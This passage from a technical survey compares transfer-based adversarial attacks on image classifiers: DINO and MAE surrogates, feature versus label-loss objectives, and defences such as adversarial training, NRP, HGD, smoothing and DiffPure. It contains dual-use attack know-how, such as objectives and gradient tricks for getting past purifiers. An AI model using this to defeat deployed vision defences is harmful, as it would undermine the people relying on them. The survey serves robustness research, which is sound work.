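- **Training of the surrogate.** With the rest of the method unchanged, DINO and MAE both worked better than the supervised ViT on every target. This is the best evidence that the surrogate's training matters to a feature attack. However, the paper reports no separate search for the supervised ViT's best layer.
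- **Type of feature.** Queries worked best for MAE and keys for DINO, though the choice mattered less for DINO. Disrupting whole tokens was always worse, which may explain part of BIA's failure on ViT-B.
- **Depth.** Success tended to rise with depth and then fell in the last layer. On VGG-16, by contrast, attacks on middle layers usually transferred best, so advice about layers does not carry over from convolutional networks to these transformers.
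- **Attention maps.** Weighting patches by attention helped with DINO and MAE and hurt with the supervised ViT. For the joint version it sometimes lowered success slightly.

Using both surrogates adds 13.7 points to the average of the two single-surrogate versions. The paper attributes this to DINO and MAE capturing complementary features, which is consistent with the DINO version being 22 points better on MLP-Mixer and the MAE version being 20 points better on ResNet-50. But attacks on several surrogates usually transfer better than attacks on one, whatever the surrogates have learned. Training a generator on two differently initialised copies of DINO would show how much of the gain comes from having a second network.

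The features, the layer and the balance between the surrogates were also chosen by average success on the targets. A real attacker could not do this, and the paper mentions no similar tuning for CDA. Joint dSVA leads CDA by only 4 points, so tuning could account for much of the lead.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) developed another label-free attack in *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*. They observe that attention relies heavily on low-frequency features, so the features in a ViT's middle and later layers become increasingly similar. Their perturbation speeds up this collapse. This resembles dispersion reduction, but it exploits a tendency transformers already have. They report strong transfer from ViTs to other transformers, convolutional networks and MLPs, and to models for other kinds of data.

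### How different are the weaknesses of the two families?

Research on label-loss attacks provides more evidence about the surrogate, but the papers interpret it in conflicting ways. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, concluded that adversarial examples do not readily transfer between transformers and convolutional networks. They compared ViTs, ordinary ResNets and BiT models, which are convolutional networks with pretraining on a larger image collection. For each pair they ran three label-loss attacks with a budget of about 16 and kept the highest success rate. These are some of their ImageNet results:

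| Surrogate | ViT-B | BiT-50 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 90.9% | 40.0% | 43.7% |
| BiT-152 | 8.2% | 28.0% | 15.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 54.1% | 89.4% |

Transfer within the ViT and ResNet families is far higher than transfer between them, which supports a division between attention and convolution, but the BiT results do not fit it. Although BiT-152 is convolutional, its perturbations fool ResNet-50 on only 15.1% of images, while those from ViT-L fool it on 43.7%. ViT-L is even a better surrogate than BiT-152 for attacking the other BiT model. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between the two BiT models is low.

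They also found that a single perturbation can fool both kinds of network. An attack with full access to a ViT and a BiT model combined their gradients and succeeded 91.8% of the time against a defence that chose one of the two at random. At that rate, the perturbation must have fooled both networks on at least 83% of images. The two networks therefore share weaknesses, but an ordinary attack on one often misses them.

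In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) asked whether perturbations from ViTs transfer badly because the models' features are weak or because the attack is. They had noticed that MI-FGSM perturbations transferred less well from DeiT-B than from DeiT-T, although DeiT-B is a more accurate version of the same transformer, with about 17 times as many parameters. The usual attack raises the error only at the final output, so it makes little direct use of what the earlier blocks have learned.

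Their remedy was to treat one transformer as a set of classifiers. They passed the class token from every block through the final classification layer and attacked all the resulting predictions together. Because the early blocks gave almost useless predictions, they then added a small module after each block and trained only these modules, for one pass over ImageNet. The table gives fooling rates for the label-loss attack DIM at a budget of 16:

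| Surrogate and attack | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-201 | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, DIM | 62.1% | 73.5% | 16.9% |
| DeiT-B, DIM | 59.1% | 64.4% | 61.4% |
| DeiT-B, all blocks | 78.4% | 83.7% | 79.1% |
| DeiT-B, all blocks with added modules | 84.9% | 89.2% | 78.9% |

With the full method, a transformer is a much better surrogate than VGG-19, even for attacking convolutional networks. Attacking all the blocks without the added modules produces about three-quarters of the gain against both kinds of target, so the convolutions in those modules are probably not the main reason for it. This supports the view of Naseer and colleagues that the weakness lay largely in the attack.

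They also tested the attacks on object detection and segmentation. DETR, a detector with attention layers, scored 38.5 mAP on clean COCO images, 19.9 under DIM from DeiT-B and 11.1 under the full method. But DETR normally uses a convolutional backbone, so this doesn't test a detector without convolution. The segmentation target was a DINO transformer that segments objects using its attention maps. Its score (intersection over union) fell from 42.7 to 32.0 under DIM and to 31.0 under the full method. Both attacks therefore transfer to a transformer that performs a different task, but the full method does hardly any more damage to it than DIM. Both attacks also raise a classification error, using the surrogate's own predictions as labels, so these results are not evidence for feature objectives.

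*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) changes how gradients pass through the surrogate. One part of the method treats the attention weights as constants when computing the gradient, so the attack does not optimize the perturbation to change them. Another part updates a random subset of patches in each round. With ViT-B as the surrogate, treating the weights as constants raised the success rate of a plain iterative attack from 27.0% to 42.5% on other transformers and from 10.6% to 18.8% on convolutional networks. Attention patterns therefore seem to be among the parts of a ViT that are more specific to the surrogate.

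This is hard to reconcile with dSVA, which gets its best results by disrupting keys and queries, the features that determine the attention weights. The explanation may be that dSVA trains a single generator on more than a million images, so it cannot exploit the attention pattern of any one image as an iterative attack can. Training dSVA with the attention weights held constant would test this explanation.

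Two of the older attacks that Wei and colleagues ran on transformer surrogates target internal features or attention maps. TAP, which pushes intermediate features away from their clean values and smooths the perturbation, averaged 33.9% on transformers, compared with 26.2% for the plain iterative attack and 49.1% for MI-FGSM. ATA tries to change which image regions the surrogate relies on, and it averaged only 2.6%. So not every attack that disrupts a transformer's features fails as BIA did on ViT-B, and the result depends heavily on which features the attack targets.

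Wei and colleagues' full method averaged 58.7% on transformers and 42.6% on convolutional networks. They concluded that the two families' features and built-in biases differ less than one might expect. The results show that the families share weaknesses, but not necessarily features, because a perturbation could change both networks' labels by disturbing different features in each. The average was also 16 points lower on convolutional networks, so the families still differ in how they respond to the attack.

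More recent work has narrowed that gap. *TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) weights each token's gradient by the size of its internal features and blurs the image slightly in every round. With a label loss, four transformer surrogates and a budget of 16, it reached an average success rate of 74.4% on four convolutional networks. The reported average on transformers is 86.9%, or 85.0% when each surrogate's success against itself is excluded. The choice of surrogate still matters a great deal. The average on convolutional networks is 58.8% from ViT-B but 83.3% from PiT-B, whose staged design is closer to that of a convolutional network.

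### Slightly robust convolutional surrogates

An attacker can also improve a convolutional surrogate without changing its architecture. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon built perturbations on versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained at different strengths. They measured strength by the maximum length of the perturbations used in training, from 0 (ordinary training) to 5. This scale is separate from the attack's budget, which was 16.

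The main attacks were targeted, so an attack succeeded only if the target network assigned the image to one particular wrong class. This is much harder than causing just any error, and it requires the two networks to use the disturbed features in similar ways. With ordinary training, the best attack succeeded on 40.0% of images for VGG-16, 3.9% for a ViT and 0.4% for CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. A training strength of 0.1 raised these rates to 78.8%, 33.4% and 11.2%. At strength 1, VGG-16 fell to 62.4%, while the ViT rose to 36.0% and CLIP to 26.7%.

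A second experiment removed the classes altogether. Springer and colleagues changed one image so that its features in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer resembled those of an unrelated image:

minimise ‖ F(y + δ) − F(x) ‖₂, with no pixel of δ larger than 16.

Here y is the image they changed and x the one they imitated. This is a feature attack with a destination, whereas BIA and LTP only push features away from where they started. The researchers then checked whether the two images also looked alike to other networks, averaging the cosine similarity of their features over 9,900 pairs:

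| Target | Strength 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| LeViT | 0.051 | 0.165 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.070 |
| CCT | 0.048 | 0.202 | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.093 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

CCT is a compact transformer that begins with convolutions. For every target, similarity rises with a little adversarial training and falls again when the training is strong. Springer and colleagues suggest that a standard network relies partly on fragile features that few other networks share, and that slight robustness makes it rely more on widely shared ones. A very robust network does not use fragile features, so perturbations built on it don't disturb the ones that standard targets use.

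The change along each row is more informative than the values themselves, because networks differ in how similar their features are for any two photographs, and the table does not include that baseline. CLIP's 0.529 at strength 0 may therefore have little to do with the attack. The ViT's similarity peaks at only 0.206, so the perturbation moves the ViT's features only part of the way towards those of the imitated image. EfficientNet-B4's numbers are close to the ViT's even though it is convolutional like the surrogate, so sharing that design evidently does not guarantee sharing the surrogate's features.

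Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested robust surrogates from several architectures, including a transformer. They prepared 36 architectures with both standard and adversarial training, but their transfer test uses only a subset. Its surrogates are DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny, and its targets are seven larger convolutional networks and ViT-B. The attack uses a label loss with a budget of 16. The table gives the average accuracy of standard targets after the attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer:

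| Surrogates | Standard targets | Standard surrogates | Adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 convolutional | 7 convolutional | 27.3% | 22.2% |
| 3 convolutional | ViT-B | 52.4% | 34.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 7 convolutional | 41.1% | 34.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | ViT-B | 33.9% | 39.5% |

Adversarial training helps convolutional surrogates most against ViT-B, where it lowers accuracy by a further 18 points, compared with 5 on convolutional targets. With this training, the three convolutional surrogates lower ViT-B's accuracy about as much as the standard ViT-Tiny does, and EfficientNet-B0 lowers it more. Adversarial training can therefore remove much of the disadvantage of attacking a transformer from a convolutional network, without any change to the surrogate's architecture.

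When the surrogate and target belong to the same architecture family, an adversarially trained surrogate produces a weaker attack than a standard one. ViT-B keeps more of its accuracy when the perturbation comes from the robust ViT-Tiny than from the standard version, as do DenseNet-201 attacked from DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B7 attacked from EfficientNet-B0. This fits the explanation from Springer and colleagues, since networks in the same family probably share some fragile features that a robust surrogate no longer uses. Awad and colleagues offer a similar account based on maps of the pixels that influence each network. In their examples, robust networks respond more to parts of an object and standard ones to fine texture. However, they downloaded the standard networks and trained the robust ones themselves, so the two groups may also differ in other aspects of training.

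The study's largest effect is on adversarially trained targets. Attacks built on standard surrogates leave these targets with an average accuracy of 48.1%, while attacks built on robust surrogates reduce it to 13.2%. The targets were trained only against changes of up to 2 pixel levels, far below the attack's budget of 16, but the budget was the same for both kinds of surrogate. Testing with only standard surrogates can therefore make an adversarially trained network look much safer than it is.

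## Adversarially trained and denoising targets

Adversarial training can improve a surrogate, but it is usually used to protect a target. Its protection varies widely. The joint version of dSVA, the generator built on two self-supervised transformers, fools one adversarially trained network on 88% of images with a perturbation budget of 10, but fools another on only 12% even with a budget of 16. Much of the difference comes from the perturbations each network was trained on.

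### Learning from its own perturbations or from borrowed ones

In multi-step adversarial training, a network learns from the worst perturbations an attack can find against it. Training looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_δ L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ], with no pixel of δ larger than the training budget,

where L is a label loss. For each batch of images, a label-loss attack takes several steps against the current weights, and the network then learns to classify the perturbed images correctly. The perturbations change as the weights do, so there is no fixed set to memorise.

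This training is slow and lowers accuracy on clean images. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) reports a drop from 76% to 64% for ResNet-50 with a training budget of only 2. Training with a single attack step is faster, but a network can learn to defeat that step without becoming robust. It distorts its gradient near the image so that one large step goes the wrong way, while several small steps still succeed. Wong, Rice and Kolter largely fixed this in 2020 by starting the single step from a random point within the budget, which gives protection close to that of multi-step training.

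Ensemble adversarial training also trains the network on perturbations computed against other, fixed networks. The network being trained cannot weaken these perturbations by distorting its own gradient, so the method helps against transferred perturbations. But it covers only the weaknesses of a few other networks, usually found with a single gradient step, and never searches thoroughly for the worst perturbation against the network being trained. An attacker who has that network's gradients can usually still defeat it.

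To fool an ensemble-trained network, a feature attack only has to overcome training against a few perturbation patterns taken from other networks. Fooling a network with multi-step adversarial training is harder, because the attack must find a weakness that a direct search during training did not remove. An average over both kinds of target would not describe either accurately.

### The Inception networks

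*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* tests dSVA and older generators on defended Inception networks. Only the networks with "ens" in their names had ensemble training, though papers often treat them all as one group. Those marked "adv" were trained on single-step perturbations computed on the network itself. The table gives success rates at a perturbation budget of 10, with standard Inception-v3 for comparison. IncRes-v2 is a version of Inception with residual connections.

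| Attack | Surrogate | Inc-v3, standard | Inc-v3adv | Inc-v3ens3 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIA | VGG-19 | 66.6% | 39.6% | 28.4% | 17.6% |
| BIA | DenseNet-169 | 75.4% | 55.9% | 43.4% | 30.5% |
| CDA | DenseNet-169 | 67.6% | 53.4% | 41.1% | 24.6% |
| CDA | ViT-B | 81.8% | 65.9% | 54.0% | 38.5% |
| dSVA | DINO | 78.5% | 66.1% | 54.1% | 43.9% |
| dSVA | MAE | 77.8% | 50.1% | 32.4% | 23.9% |
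| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 89.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% | 52.5% |

Three of the table's columns show Inception-v3 networks that differ only in training. Ensemble training protects better than single-step training against every attack, but the joint version of dSVA still fools Inc-v3ens3 on two-thirds of images. The MAE version's success rate drops 45 points from the standard network to Inc-v3ens3, while the DINO version's drops 24. One possible explanation is that ensemble training mainly makes networks less reliant on fine texture, which the paper associates with MAE, but the comparison doesn't test this directly.

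The feature objective helps only modestly against defended networks. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, BIA beats the label-loss generator CDA by 2 to 6 points on these networks. When CDA and the DINO version of dSVA each use one transformer surrogate, they score almost the same on both defended versions of Inception-v3. The joint version of dSVA leads CDA by 13 to 14 points, but it uses two surrogates.

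The paper also counts EfficientNet-B0 with AdvProp as a defended network, but AdvProp uses perturbed images mainly to improve ordinary accuracy. Nearly all the rates for this network are also whole multiples of 1/138, so they appear to be based on only 138 of the 1,000 test images. Its 89% rate under joint dSVA is therefore poor evidence about defences.

An iterative feature attack gives a less favourable picture. Naseer and colleagues developed SSP, short for self-supervised perturbation, which adds random noise to an image and then increases the distance between its clean and perturbed features in VGG-16. This is close to LTP's objective, but without a generator. The table gives the accuracy left after attacks from VGG-16 at a budget of 16, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

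| Target | Training | MI-FGSM | DIM | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Standard | 20.4% | 14.7% | 5.3% |
| Inception-v3 | Single-step | 43.0% | 35.8% | 25.9% |
| Inception-v3 | Ensemble | 42.0% | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| IncRes-v2 | Standard | 26.8% | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| IncRes-v2 | Ensemble | 62.0% | 53.7% | 58.0% |

SSP beats the label-loss attack DIM on the standard networks and on the one with single-step training, but loses to it on both ensemble-trained networks. SSP still does better by top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. Naseer and colleagues infer that label-loss attacks tend to push an image into a neighbouring class, while SSP pushes it further away. Each attack used its own customary settings, so differences in how they search for a perturbation may explain some of these results. Still, BIA, unlike SSP,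 keeps its lead over a label loss after ensemble training.

### Recent robust networks

The dSVA experiments also cover eight more recent robust classifiers. Success at a budget of 10 would have been too low for a useful comparison, so these tests used 16. Even then, no attack fooled any of the eight on more than 26.3% of images. Five of them appear here, with figures rounded to whole percentages:

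| Robust target | Clean accuracy | BIA, DenseNet-169 | CDA, ViT-B | dSVA, DINO | dSVA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61% | 14% | 13% | 19% | 20% |
| ViT-B | 72% | 19% | 9% | 24% | 21% |
| Swin-B | 82% | 23% | 19% | 26% | 24% |
| XCiT-S12 | 85% | 17% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 87% | 10% | 9% | 13% | 12% |

*The clean accuracies follow from the attack rates. Every rate for ResNet-50, for example, is a whole number of images out of 606, so the network must have labelled 606 of the 1,000 test images correctly.*

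The dSVA paper reports that BIA from DenseNet-169 fools a standard ResNet-50 on 86% of images at a budget of 10, but fools the robust ResNet-50 on only 14%, despite a larger budget. The two targets have the same architecture and learned to classify the same kind of photograph, so sharing convolution with the surrogate isn't enough for an attack to transfer. The standard network must also have become sensitive to the patterns that the surrogate's features respond to, and robust training evidently removes most of that sensitivity.

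The large advantage that transformers have over convolutional networks on standard targets also disappears here. The same perturbations fool the robust ViT-B and Swin-B more often than the robust ResNet-50, and ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, is the hardest of the five to fool. A standard Swin-B was fooled on 17% of images at a budget of 10, and the robust one is fooled on 23% at a budget of 16. Because the budgets differ, these figures do not show that robust training harmed Swin-B. The five robust networks also differ in training method and accuracy, so the table can't be used to rank the architectures themselves.

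The feature objective still does slightly better on robust targets. Averaged over all eight networks, BIA beats CDA by 3 to 4 points with each of the three convolutional surrogates. Without a noise control, though, it is hard to tell how much of a rate near 10% is due to the perturbation's design.

The dSVA paper argues that adversarially trained networks must still use the same essential features as other classifiers, so an attack that destroys those features will defeat the defence. Success on half to two-thirds of images supports this argument for ensemble-trained networks. The argument does not by itself explain why more than 70% of the images survive every attack on the recent networks.

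### Taking clean errors out of the benchmark scores

The misclassification rates in Wang and colleagues' TransferAttack benchmark need correcting for errors on clean images. Many attacks score between 39% and 41% on the adversarially trained network, though the same attacks range from 7.5% to about 25% on a standard ViT. Attacks that differ this much on the ViT would be unlikely to score so similarly on the adversarially trained network unless most of that score came from images it misclassifies without any attack.

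If E is the target's clean error rate and M its misclassification rate under attack, the share of correctly classified images that the attack newly fools is

(M − E) / (1 − E).

The formula assumes that images the target already got wrong stay wrong. With 62% clean accuracy, the clean error rate E is 38%, so MI-FGSM's 40.6% error rate includes only 2.6 points of new errors. Dividing 2.6 by the 62% of images the target originally got right gives a success rate of about 4%.

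The 62% clean accuracy is an estimate, but two comparisons support it. First, Wang and colleagues and the dSVA paper both credit their networks to the training method of Wong, Rice and Kolter, and the dSVA paper's ResNet-50 correctly classified 60.6% of what is evidently the same test set. Second, both papers ran TGR and ATT, two label-loss attacks built on a ViT, at a budget of 16. The dSVA experiments counted newly fooled images directly and found 11.6% and 12.0%. The formula converts the benchmark's 45.4% and 45.2% to 11.9% and 11.6% if clean accuracy is 62%, but to 9.9% and 9.6% if it is 60.6%. The higher value probably fits better because perturbations accidentally correct a few images, which the formula ignores.

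The next table applies the 62% estimate to the other scores. DANAA, like FIA and RPA, weights features by their estimated importance to the classifier.

| Attack | Objective | Reported misclassification | Estimated share newly fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Label loss | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Label loss | 40.6% | 4.2% |
| ILA | Features | 40.0% | 3.2% |
| FIA | Features | 41.1% | 5.0% |
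| LTP | Features, generator | 41.1% | 5.0% |
| dSVA | Features, generator | 42.5% | 7.3% |
| DANAA | Features | 43.4% | 8.7% |
| P2FA | Features | 43.9% | 9.5% |
| BFA | Features | 44.6% | 10.6% |
| RPA | Features | 45.0% | 11.3% |
| GRA | Label loss | 49.7% | 18.9% |
| OPS | Label loss | 60.9% | 36.9% |

Clean error makes up most of every score, from about 62% for OPS to 96% for I-FGSM, which obscures large differences between the attacks. GRA's reported score is only about a fifth higher than MI-FGSM's, but GRA newly fools more than four times as many images. The smallest values are the least certain, since MI-FGSM's 4.2% would fall to 2.0% at a clean accuracy of 60.6%. The choice of clean accuracy does not change the order of the attacks.

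Feature attacks do worse on this network than on transformers. BFA beat GRA on all four attention-based targets in the benchmark, but here it newly fools only about half as many images as GRA. LTP drops the most, from 94.1% on Swin to about 5% on this network. The benchmark may understate dSVA, which fooled 19.6% of images on the robust ResNet-50 tested in the dSVA paper. The benchmark's version is also weaker on a standard ResNet-50 despite a larger budget (68.0% at 16, compared with 81.7% at 10 in the original tests), so its generator probably differs from the original.

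Clean error has little effect on targeted success rates, because a network rarely gives an image one particular wrong label by chance. CFM mixes features from clean images into the surrogate's layers while building the perturbation. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it makes VGG-16 choose the attacker's label on 54.2% of images, but the adversarially trained network does so on only 0.2%. OPS is again an exception, succeeding on 45.2% of images against the adversarially trained network and only 19.7% against VGG-16.

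### Attacking beyond the training budget

A budget of 16 is far larger than the budgets used to train most robust ImageNet networks. Awad and colleagues trained theirs at a budget of 2, and 4 is another common choice. Fooling such a network at 16 does not refute a claim that it is robust at 4.

For a linear read-out, y = w · x, a perturbation with budget ε can change y by at most ε Σ|wᵢ|, so the worst case at a budget of 16 is four times the worst case at 4. A read-out that only just withstands every perturbation at 4 will fail under the worst ones at 16. Deep networks are not linear, but training one at 4 gives no general reason to expect it to be robust at 16.

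Yet most feature attacks from standard surrogates fail even with this advantage. The budget is large enough for a well-chosen perturbation to succeed, so these perturbations must mostly change the image in ways that have little effect on robust networks. Awad and colleagues' results support this, since attacks from robust surrogates did far more damage to robust targets than attacks from standard surrogates at the same budget.

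In a similar case from the benchmark, DRA fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that its gradients better follow the distribution of real images, then attacks it with a label loss. DRA scores 70.8% on the adversarially trained network, which means it newly fools about 53% of images. Running BIA or LTP on this surrogate would show whether the usual surrogates are what limits feature attacks.

### Four defences that use denoising or noise

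Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and use a model called a purifier, such as HGD, NRP or DiffPure, to try to remove the perturbation before classification. Randomised smoothing instead adds noise and takes a vote.

HGD stands for high-level representation guided denoiser. A denoiser that restores pixels almost perfectly can still leave small errors that grow as they pass through the classifier. HGD therefore compares images by their features. During training, a label-loss attack perturbs an image, and the denoiser estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. A fixed classifier then processes both the cleaned image and the original, and the denoiser learns to reduce the difference between their features near the output:

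minimise ‖ F(D(x′)) − F(x) ‖₁,

where D is the denoiser. LTP increases a distance between features and HGD reduces one, but HGD works at a deeper layer and learns from label-loss attacks.

NRP, or neural representation purifier, learns from a feature attack. Naseer and colleagues trained it on 25,000 COCO photographs in a repeated cycle:

1. Add random noise to a clean image, then use SSP to push its VGG features away from those of the original.
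2. Pass the perturbed image through the purifier.
3. Compare the result with the original by its VGG features and by its pixels, and have a second network, the critic, judge whether it looks like a clean image.
4. Update the purifier to reduce a weighted sum of these three losses, in which the features have by far the largest weight.
5. Update the critic to tell cleaned images from originals.

The training uses no labels, so the same purifier can protect a classifier or a detector. The purifier has no direct connection from input to output, because that could carry the perturbation through. When Naseer and colleagues removed the feature loss, the purifier learned nothing useful.

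Randomised smoothing adds different Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. It comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely labels under noise of standard deviation σ. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With pixels on a scale of 0 to 1, σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, R is about 1.16. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 16 levels produces a perturbation of length 24.3. The guarantee therefore says nothing about most attacks at this budget, although smoothing may still help in practice.

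DiffPure uses a diffusion model, a network that creates images by removing noise in many small steps. It first mixes the attacked image with noise,

x_t = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · z,

where z is Gaussian noise and a smaller α means more of it. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. The noise is supposed to drown the perturbation, after which the model redraws the fine detail. Too little noise leaves some of the perturbation in place, and too much can change the object itself. The diffusion model does not need to have seen any adversarial images.

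### How feature attacks fare against them

Wang and colleagues tested all four defences at a budget of 16. These are misclassification rates, with an undefended VGG-16 for comparison:

| Attack | Objective | VGG-16 | HGD | NRP | Smoothing | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Label loss | 36.5% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 26.2% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Label loss | 57.9% | 17.9% | 58.5% | 27.4% | 13.3% |
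| ILA | Features | 68.7% | 16.2% | 52.5% | 27.1% | 11.3% |
| FIA | Features | 71.2% | 19.2% | 58.4% | 28.0% | 12.1% |
| RPA | Features | 85.8% | 58.3% | 70.8% | 33.2% | 23.6% |
| P2FA | Features | 97.9% | 66.3% | 79.5% | 32.2% | 22.2% |
| BFA | Features | 94.1% | 78.0% | 79.7% | 33.0% | 26.0% |
| LTP | Features, generator | 99.8% | 97.3% | 69.8% | 29.4% | 26.0% |
| dSVA | Features, generator | 90.3% | 72.7% | 15.3% | 33.2% | 46.9% |
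| CDA | Label loss, generator | 99.2% | 94.8% | 70.8% | 31.3% | 32.5% |
| GRA | Label loss | 84.6% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 43.1% | 41.3% |
| OPS | Label loss | 98.8% | 98.1% | 92.5% | 69.4% | 88.9% |

The smoothing scores, like those for the adversarially trained network, need to be corrected for clean error. Weak attacks cluster between 26% and 28%, so clean error is probably about 26%. If so, BFA newly fools about 9% of images and LTP about 5%, compared with 23% for GRA. Clean error matters much less for HGD, because its error rate under one weak attack in the benchmark was only 1.4%.

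HGD defends well against simple label-loss attacks, the kind it was trained on, but LTP succeeds on almost every image. Matching clean features near the output does not help if the denoiser fails to detect the perturbation. LTP's success probably does not come from its feature objective, since CDA also uses a generator and does nearly as well with a label loss.

DiffPure is much more effective against LTP, holding it to 26.0%. It is less effective against dSVA, which reaches 46.9%, the highest rate among the feature attacks in the table. A feature attack that defeats one purifier may therefore do poorly against another, so no single denoised target can represent them all.

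BFA also beats GRA on HGD and NRP but loses to it on smoothing and DiffPure, the two defences that add noise. This is plausibly because GRA's averaged gradients favour perturbations that still work under noise, while BFA's focus on shared features gives no particular protection against it.

A simpler comparison, between MI-FGSM and TIM, supports the same conclusion. TIM is MI-FGSM with the gradient smoothed across neighbouring pixels, which makes the perturbation coarser. Both attacks score 57.9% on VGG-16, and TIM does worse on Swin, but TIM scores 32.3% on DiffPure while MI-FGSM scores 13.3%. The perturbation's texture can therefore determine whether it survives purification, even when the objective stays the same. Adding this smoothing to BFA would show how much of its weakness against DiffPure comes from fine texture.

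Feature attacks score low against DiffPure, but other transfer attacks can succeed. Zhao and colleagues tested 23 attacks against 11 defences and found DiffPure vulnerable to transferred perturbations, despite its leading results against attackers with full access. OPS does even more damage in the benchmark, at 88.9%.

### Conflicting results for NRP

NRP did far better in its original tests than in the benchmark. Naseer and colleagues placed the purifier in front of the ensemble-trained IncRes-v2 and attacked from a ResNet-152 at a budget of 16. MI-FGSM succeeded on 5.8% of images with NRP and 15.1% with HGD. In the benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM succeeds on 17.9% with HGD, which is close to the earlier rate, but on 58.5% with NRP, about ten times the earlier rate.

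The classifier behind the purifier may explain part of the gap, because an ensemble-trained network already resists many transferred perturbations. In the benchmark, MI-FGSM does about as well against NRP as against the undefended VGG-16. When Wang and colleagues built the attack on four convolutional surrogates at once, its score rose to 93.8% with NRP but only to 63.0% with HGD. Perhaps the classifier behind NRP was closely related to one of those surrogates and the purifier removed little of the perturbation.

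Against dSVA, however, NRP seems to work very well. The same perturbations cause errors on about 90% of images for VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, but only 15.3% for the classifier behind NRP. In the benchmark, NRP copes better with dSVA, which is built on transformers, than with LTP. One might have expected the reverse, because NRP learned from disruptions of VGG's features and LTP resembles SSP.

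### Protecting detectors and segmentation networks

SSP transfers across tasks as well as between classifiers. Naseer and colleagues used VGG-16 features to perturb images for two detectors, with a budget of 16. RetinaNet's mAP fell from 53.8 to 5.2 and Mask R-CNN's from 59.5 to 9.7. SegNet, a segmentation network, labelled 79.7% of pixels correctly before the attack and 32.6% after it. These targets are all convolutional, so the results add to the early cross-task evidence but don't test a different architecture.

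To test the purifier on other tasks, Naseer and colleagues used CDA, which NRP had not seen in training. The table gives results for Mask R-CNN, with a CDA generator trained on ImageNet images and a budget of 16:

| Defence | Detection mAP, clean | Detection mAP, attacked | Segmentation mAP, clean | Segmentation mAP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 8.1 | 56.8 | 7.3 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 54.6 | 14.5 | 51.5 | 13.4 |
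| NRP | 54.4 | 50.3 | 51.3 | 47.3 |

NRP restores most of the lost performance without any training for detection or segmentation. It lowers scores on clean images by about 5.5 points. JPEG compression lowers them by about the same amount but barely helps under attack, so blurring away some fine detail is not enough to explain NRP's recovery.

This is good evidence that one purifier can protect networks for several tasks, but weaker evidence that those networks share features, because a purifier that removes the perturbation from the pixels would help any later network, whatever features it uses. The test also does not show whether NRP can protect a detector from SSP or LTP, because CDA maximises a label loss.

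### When the attacker knows about the purifier

An attacker who knows about a purifier can treat it and the classifier as one network and compute gradients through both. When the purifier's gradient is unavailable or unhelpful, the attacker can use BPDA, which still runs the image through the purifier but replaces the purifier's gradient with an approximation. The simplest version computes the gradient as though the purifier had returned the image unchanged. This often works because a purifier is meant to change the image only slightly.

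Naseer and colleagues tested a limited version of this threat. Their attacker knew NRP's training data and method but not its weights, so it trained a substitute purifier and placed it in front of ResNet-152. The attack combined BPDA with a strong label-loss attack that transforms the image and smooths the gradient. Against the ensemble-trained IncRes-v2, the label-loss attack alone succeeded on 47.7% of images without a purifier and 17.8% with NRP. Adding BPDA with a substitute purifier gave 16.1% or 18.8% against NRP, depending on the substitute's design, a gain of at most one percentage point.

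That is encouraging for the defence, but the attacker still had to transfer the perturbation from one purifier to another as well as from one classifier to another. An attacker with NRP's weights would not have to transfer it between purifiers. Naseer and colleagues note that earlier image-processing defences failed against attackers with full access.

Defences that use randomness need a different approach. Against smoothing, an attacker can average gradients over many noisy copies, although the guarantee still holds for perturbations shorter than R. Against DiffPure, the gradient passes through many denoising steps and varies with the noise, so computing it is slow and uncertain. DiffPure may therefore look stronger than it is in tests with full access. A transfer attack avoids this problem because it doesn't compute that gradient.

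A feature attack could take a purifier P into account by placing it in front of the surrogate during the attack. LTP's objective would then become

maximise ‖ F(P(x′)) − F(x) ‖²,

so the perturbation would have to disturb the features that remain after cleaning. Wang and colleagues' benchmark builds its attacks without such a step, so its purifier results describe feature attacks that make no attempt to survive purification.

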